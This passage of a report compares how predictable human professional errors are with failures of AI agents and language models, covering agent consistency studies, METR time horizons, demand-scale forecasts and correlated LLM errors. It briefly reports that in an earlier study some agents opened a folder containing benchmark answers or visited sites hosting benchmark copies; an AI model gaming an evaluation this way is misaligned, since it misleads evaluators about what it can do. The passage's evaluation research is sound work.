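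Most of the published criticism concerns whether Centaur explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think and could in principle be fitted to data unrelated to human minds. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the related point that comparing outputs alone may not distinguish a system that thinks as people do from one that doesn't.

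This criticism matters little to an employer who only wants to know which invoices a clerk will get wrong, because a forecast can be accurate without explaining anything. It matters more when conditions change, because a model that has learned only what people did in the past may have no basis for predicting what they will do in a situation it has no data on. Maia-3, which learned nothing about time trouble, matched players' moves in those positions almost five percentage points less often than Dziwniel and Lu's largest model, although it was close behind in ordinary play.

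A more immediate problem for predicting professional errors is that Centaur's training data come from experiments. Laboratory findings about bias often shrink or disappear at work, as the section on bias showed, and predicting which of two gambles a volunteer will choose is little evidence that Centaur can predict what a surgeon will do during an operation. Someone would have to test it on professionals' decisions and count its false alarms.

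### Did the professions already know?

These studies cast doubt on the claim that we know how people fail. If it takes a model trained on well over 100,000 hospital visits to show which patients emergency doctors misjudge, neither the doctors nor their hospital can have known.

In chess, people could often tell which positions had led to a blunder. Anderson and colleagues showed chess players on two internet forums pairs of endgame positions, with the ratings and clocks, and asked which position the player had blundered in. The forum members were right 69% of the time and the model 79%. Because each question paired a blunder with a sound move, these percentages are equivalent to AUCs of 0.69 and 0.79. Without a tablebase, the forum members had about two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing.

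Emergency doctors knew that a blocked artery can cause vague symptoms and that they were missing some blockages, but they didn't know in which patients. Before testing became widespread, emergency departments failed to diagnose between 2% and 11% of blockages. Hospitals responded by testing more patients, which helped to greatly reduce the number of missed blockages. This is the sort of safeguard that Schneier and Sanders have in mind, and it worked without anyone predicting individual errors. But it was expensive, because doctors who can't tell which patients they are likely to misjudge have to test many who don't need it. Doctors also still overlooked a group of patients at high risk.

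The objection is therefore right about what the professions knew, at least for individual cases. But the model found a pattern in records that the hospital had been keeping for years, so the objection doesn't show that human errors are unpredictable. An employer who relies on the familiarity of human error when choosing between a doctor and a machine should ask whether anyone has done this analysis for the decisions in question.

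## How well AI failures can be predicted by the same tests

In principle, an AI system's errors are easier to study than a doctor's, because a tester can rerun the system as often as she likes. Most of the relevant research from 2025 and 2026 concerns large language models (LLMs) and agents, which are LLMs that work through a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser.

### The same task five times

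Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, or sets of standard tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve looking things up online, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

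Each agent attempted every task five times. If it succeeded in a share p of its attempts, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The agents' overall scores range from 0.55 to 0.87 on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the researchers publish their results.

We can compare these scores with people's by converting them into the chance that two attempts at the same task end the same way, which is about 72% for the least consistent agent and 92% for the most consistent. The radiologists in the first section who re-read CT scans had no major disagreement with their own earlier reading 68% of the time, and fingerprint examiners repeated about 90% of their decisions. The best agents are therefore about as consistent as the examiners, but they had an easier test. The examiners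 saw the prints again after months, while the agents worked under identical conditions, with the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words turned off wherever the provider allowed it.

An agent can be consistent without being accurate. The least accurate agent succeeded only 16.7% of the time but had a consistency score of 0.80, higher than most, because it tended to fail the same tasks every time.

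Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper*, an earlier version of the study, reported much lower consistency scores, from 30% to 75%. Its formula wrongly gave zero to any task on which the five attempts didn't all end the same way, so those figures are really the share of tasks with five identical outcomes. That share is still useful to know, but the agents in that version could open a folder containing some of GAIA's answers, and some agents went to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The researchers have since closed these loopholes.

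Rabanser and colleagues also varied the conditions. They made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats and the names of data fields, and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. When tools failed, 13 of the 15 agents kept at least 92% of their normal accuracy. Rewording did more damage, which the researchers call counterintuitive. The agents kept between 76% and 96% of their accuracy, with a median of 87%. The study therefore measured how much rewording reduces each agent's accuracy, and few professions have such precise measurements of the conditions under which their members fail.

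With every model, the agents in the airline tasks broke the rules most often by charging or refunding the wrong amount. A company could guard against that error by having someone check every charge and refund.

### Do agents know when they have failed?

After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. They scored calibration as 1 minus the average gap between confidence and actual success. Scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.93, so the worst agent's confidence was off by 64 percentage points on average and the best agent's by 7. Recent models are noticeably better calibrated than older ones, which weakens Schneier and Sanders's complaint that an LLM sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong.

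Discrimination has improved much less. The agents' AUCs, which measure how often an agent was more confident about a success than about a failure, run from 0.54 to 0.75, with a median of 0.65. The most accurate agent succeeded on 80% of its tasks but had an AUC of 0.54, so its confidence was almost no help in identifying the 20% it failed. Newer models are generally better at telling their successes from their failures on the airline tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent are worse.

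In the earlier version of the study, predictability was the weakest part of reliability across all the agents. In the current table, most of the leading agents score higher on predictability than on consistency, but that doesn't show that their failures have become easier to predict. The overall predictability score is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so it can rise just because a model becomes more accurate. A model that is right half the time and always gives its confidence as 50% scores 0.75, while one that is right 90% of the time and always gives 90% scores 0.91. The second is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail, because each model gives the same confidence for every task.

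The most comparable human figure in the previous sections comes from the medical residents, whose wish to consult a further resource on a case predicted their errors with an AUC of about 0.55, at the lower end of the agents' range. The two tests differ too much to show that agents recognize their own errors better than doctors do, but they give little support to the idea that only people know when they are wrong.

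Errors in a benchmark's answer key make agents look worse at judging their own accuracy than they are. When Rabanser and colleagues included the 24 faulty tasks in the airline benchmark, the agents' calibration was clearly worse. An agent that solves a task and is confident in its answer will look overconfident if the key marks that answer wrong.

### Predicting a success rate from the length of a task

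The most widely quoted forecast of AI performance is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's researchers paid skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and recorded how long each took. They then had AI agents attempt the same tasks several times each, and fitted a curve linking the agent's success rate to the human time. If a task takes a person t hours, the curve gives the chance of success as

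1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

The horizon h is the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time, and β says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In March 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour. A β of about 0.6 reproduces both figures and gives these forecasts:

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted chance that the model succeeds |
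|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

On this curve, a model with a 12-hour horizon fails nearly one in five tasks that take a person an hour. An employer who wanted 99% success would have to limit the model to tasks that take a person about 20 seconds.

Rare failures are as hard to measure in AI as they are in nuclear crews. METR doesn't publish 99% time horizons, and any such figure would be unreliable. Estimating them would take about 300 very different tasks at each length (METR, 2026). Almost none of the tasks could be faulty, because if 2% were impossible to pass, no model could reach 99% on tasks of any length.

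A 2% failure rate on one-minute tasks is also an extrapolation. In a later post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that LLMs occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and do so more often than the curve predicts. These few failures distort the whole curve. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its record had improved.

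### Why recent horizons are unreliable

METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it then used. According to METR (2026), that set has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more and none takes more than 30. A model that can do most of the tasks fails too few to show where its limit is.

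Even for horizons below 16 hours, the uncertainty is wide. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The choice of tasks matters most. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because it did very well on five public machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

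The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by professionals fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When nobody completed a task, a researcher guessed its length, and 80% of those guesses fall within a factor of four. Errors in these times carry over into the forecast of AI performance.

An error in the horizon changes the forecast of success only modestly, because predicted success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Doubling Opus 4.6's horizon would raise its predicted success on a 12-hour task from 50% to 60%, and halving it would lower the prediction to 40%. Human reliability analysts counted an estimate as precise if it was within a factor of ten of the truth. METR's forecasts are better than that for frequent failures, but nobody has good figures for rare failures by either AI or people.

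METR also tested how well different curves predict results they weren't fitted to. The researcher left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and compared its forecast with the model's results on the missing family. The curve that predicted best gave every model the same slope, β, so that only h differed. Giving each model its own slope added more noise than information. Success therefore seems to fall with task length in much the same way for different models, which is useful to know before a new model comes out.

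Task length is still a weak predictor of which tasks a model will fail. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, about two-thirds of its failures in this range were on tasks it never solved.

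Asking repeatedly, as Schneier and Sanders suggest, would help with the third of the tasks that GPT-5 passed only sometimes, but not with the third that it always failed. A tester who had run the tasks in that second group a few times would know, though, that the next attempt would fail.

### Outside the test

METR's forecasts apply to tasks like the ones it tests, which are self-contained and have a clear right answer that a computer can check. The horizon can be far shorter in other kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision, partly because models interpret images poorly, and it says Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making real coffee is about two minutes. In some work, task length may not predict success at all. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance software jobs, a job's price, which should reflect the hours it takes, did not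 correlate with whether a model could do it. The METR researcher who reports this says he still doesn't know why.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's November 2026 results include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve quickly at work whose success a computer can check, but were weaker where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

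So we can predict that current models tend to fail at work that needs judgement and has no quick check. This is probably because developers train models by rewarding successes that a computer can verify, and a good choice of research topic is harder to verify that way. The prediction is broad, like the claim that tired people make more mistakes, and METR's new tests have only begun to measure the size of the effect.

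Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between tests and work is large and growing. He compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that real research tasks are messier and the horizons much shorter. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. He mostly criticizes people who extend the trend into the future, and METR itself warns against reading its horizon as a forecast for ordinary jobs. Company data are not a neutral sample either, because staff choose which tasks to give an AI, but they are closer to what an employer wants to know.

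### Which question will the model get wrong?

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to predict individual failures. They collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and had an LLM follow written instructions to rate each question's demands on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. For example, a puzzle about what one character wrongly believes may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic. The LLM's ratings agreed well with those of human raters.

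The researchers then ran 15 LLMs on all the questions. An LLM's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it gets half of the questions right. If an LLM has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, we should expect it to fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the LLM's ability there is only 2. In practice, the researchers trained a separate statistical model for each LLM. It used the question's ratings, plus a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, to estimate the probability that the LLM would answer correctly.

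| Questions in the test | AUC | Average gap between forecast and result |
|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| From tasks held back from training | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| From whole benchmarks held back from training | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

These figures are averages over the 15 LLMs, weighted toward the more accurate ones. Predictions based only on an LLM's average accuracy would have an AUC of 0.5. The researchers also trained a language model to predict success from the text of the question. It did just as well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones (0.79), and took 300 hours of computing for each LLM instead of four seconds.

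The fall to 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks is the important result for an employer, whose work won't match any benchmark. It was largest for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering and lost 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to their 20 benchmarks, which leave many combinations of demands uncovered and contain too few questions that the best models get wrong. They expect better coverage to make forecasts for new tasks as good as those for familiar ones, but they haven't shown this.

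According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary written after *Nature* published the work, the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. In the 2025 version of the work, the AUCs for these two models were 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, and 0.85 and 0.84 on new tasks. The 88% is therefore probably an AUC for familiar tasks, not the share of correct predictions.

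Even so, these are among the best forecasts of single errors in the research covered so far. The chess model that used the position, the ratings and the clock had an AUC of 0.79, and the model that predicted disagreement between eye doctors had 0.78. But the AI questions ranged from very easy to extremely hard, which makes ranking easier. A fairer comparison would use only the kind of questions that one profession handles.

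Zhou and colleagues also had an advantage over anyone studying doctors, because they could build a record of 16,108 decisions for each LLM, with the right answer to every one. The radiologist in the previous section who reads 50 scans a day would need about a year and a half to make as many decisions, and somebody would still have to work out which were wrong.

As in the radiology example, a smaller share of warnings is right when errors are rarer. GPT-4o got 29% of the questions wrong and OpenAI's o1 got 16% wrong. If the risk scores follow normal distributions and we set a threshold that catches three-quarters of each model's errors, about 65% of the warnings about GPT-4o would be right, compared with about 40% of those about o1.

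The study also gives evidence that AI failures follow difficulty to a considerable degree rather than occurring at random, even if not exactly as people's do. Higher demands generally went with more failures on the study's scales, which the researchers based largely on human psychology and wrote in terms that people can understand. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on the less demanding tests of reasoning and below 15% on the most demanding.

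### What people expect of a model

A forecast from 18 scales doesn't help a user who has never seen the scales. Most people predict what a chatbot will get wrong from what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these predictions in *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?*, collecting about 19,000 examples of how people change their expectations of one answer after seeing another, across 79 kinds of task.

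People can often infer from someone's success at a hard task that they can do an easier one. Somebody who can solve a calculus problem, for example, can nearly always do long division. This inference may fail with an LLM, so a user who has watched it solve the harder problem may trust it with the easier one and get a wrong answer. "Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?" (Vafa et al., 2024) found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse than less capable ones on the questions people choose to give them. A more capable model gives users more reason to trust it, even in areas where it is still weak.

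This supports part of Schneier and Sanders's argument, since the errors surprised the people who relied on the model. But the finding concerns users' expectations, and a tester with the records could have foreseen many of the same errors.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* that questions people consider easy are also easier for LLMs. But at every level of difficulty, the models made errors that the people checking them did not reliably catch. Newer models were less likely than older ones to avoid a question, and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer.

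Those models are now old, and later ones make far fewer mistakes on easy questions, but Opus 4.6 still occasionally fails at very short tasks. One of METR's alternative curves allows for such failures by capping every model's chance of success at 99.5%. The idea comes from research on people, who seem to fail at trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. People and AI both slip on easy tasks, but we may be better at recognising the human slips.

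Some surprising LLM failures were predictable from how the models are trained. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that because LLMs learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, they should do better when the right answer is a likely sequence of words, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. They tested this with a simple cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

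This counts as a forecast because the researchers derived it from the training before testing the models, and it gave the direction of the effect. It also held for a later model, OpenAI's o1. When McCoy and colleagues gave o1 the same kind of test in 2024, it did much better overall, but its accuracy still ranged from 47% on the least likely answers to 92% on the most likely. Zhou and Pacchiardi's general scales include a related rating of how unusual a question is.

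### Human and AI errors on the same items

Most comparisons of people and AI compare only their error rates, but finding out whether they get the same things wrong requires results for both on the same items. People and models attempted METR's tasks under similar conditions. However, METR used the people's attempts to measure how long each task takes, and left failed attempts out of those times because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. The result shows how AI success varies with the time people need, but not where people fail.

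In an image recognition study, *Beyond Accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) showed the same pictures to people and neural networks and measured how often both were right or both were wrong. Some agreement is expected by chance. If a person and a network are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of the pictures and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. The researchers' measure, error consistency, is 0 at this chance level and 1 at complete agreement, so a match on 91% of the pictures would score 0.5.

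They found that the networks of the time made very similar errors to one another, whatever their design, but that their errors overlapped with people's only slightly more than chance would produce. A person's mistakes were therefore almost useless for predicting a network's. In a larger comparison in 2021, Geirhos and other colleagues found that people and networks still made mistakes on different images, but that the overlap often grew when the networks had been trained on far more images. How closely an AI system's errors resemble people's therefore depends partly on its training, as Schneier and Sanders hoped, and can change from one generation to the next.

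The similarity between networks matters for safety as much as their difference from people, because a second opinion helps only if the second reader makes different mistakes. Fingerprint examiners differ enough in their mistakes that a second examiner would have caught all the false matches and most of the wrong exclusions.

LLMs seem to share more of their errors than human professionals do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them.

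Copies of a single model are an extreme case of shared error. If 1,000 hospitals each employ a radiologist who tends to miss one kind of nodule, the kind will mostly differ between radiologists, so a patient who gets a second opinion elsewhere has a good chance of a correct reading. If all 1,000 use the same model and it always misses one kind, the second opinion will repeat the mistake. But the shared error is also easier to predict, because once anyone finds it, all 1,000 hospitals know where their systems are weak, whereas they can infer little about other radiologists from one radiologist's weakness.

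### When a new version arrives

What testers learn about one model may not apply to the next, and developers replace models quickly. METR's public tasks include six that Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once. METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart two months after adding Opus 4.5.

| Public task | Opus 4.5 succeeded | Opus 4.6 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Local research | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic regression | 0% | 83% |
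| Training a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| Speeding up a program that runs a model | 25% | 100% |
| Predicting how results change with scale | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's faulty embedding | 50% | 100% |

A list of Opus 4.5's failures on these six tasks would have been wrong about Opus 4.6 on five of them, because the newer model had improved. But the table covers only tasks on which Opus 4.5 had room to improve, so it can't show whether Opus 4.6 fails at anything Opus 4.5 could do. Employers who have arranged work around an old model's weaknesses most need to know about any such new failures.

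More accurate models aren't always more predictable. In the latest results from Rabanser and colleagues, the newest models from all three companies were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than the models they replaced.

The ratings of Zhou and colleagues describe the questions, so they still apply when a new model comes out. The researchers have to run the new model on the questions once to measure its abilities, and can then forecast its failures question by question. Similarly, a hospital could keep old scans with confirmed diagnoses and test each new version of an AI tool on all of them before using it on patients. With a newly hired radiologist, the hospital would have to wait for most of that evidence to build up.
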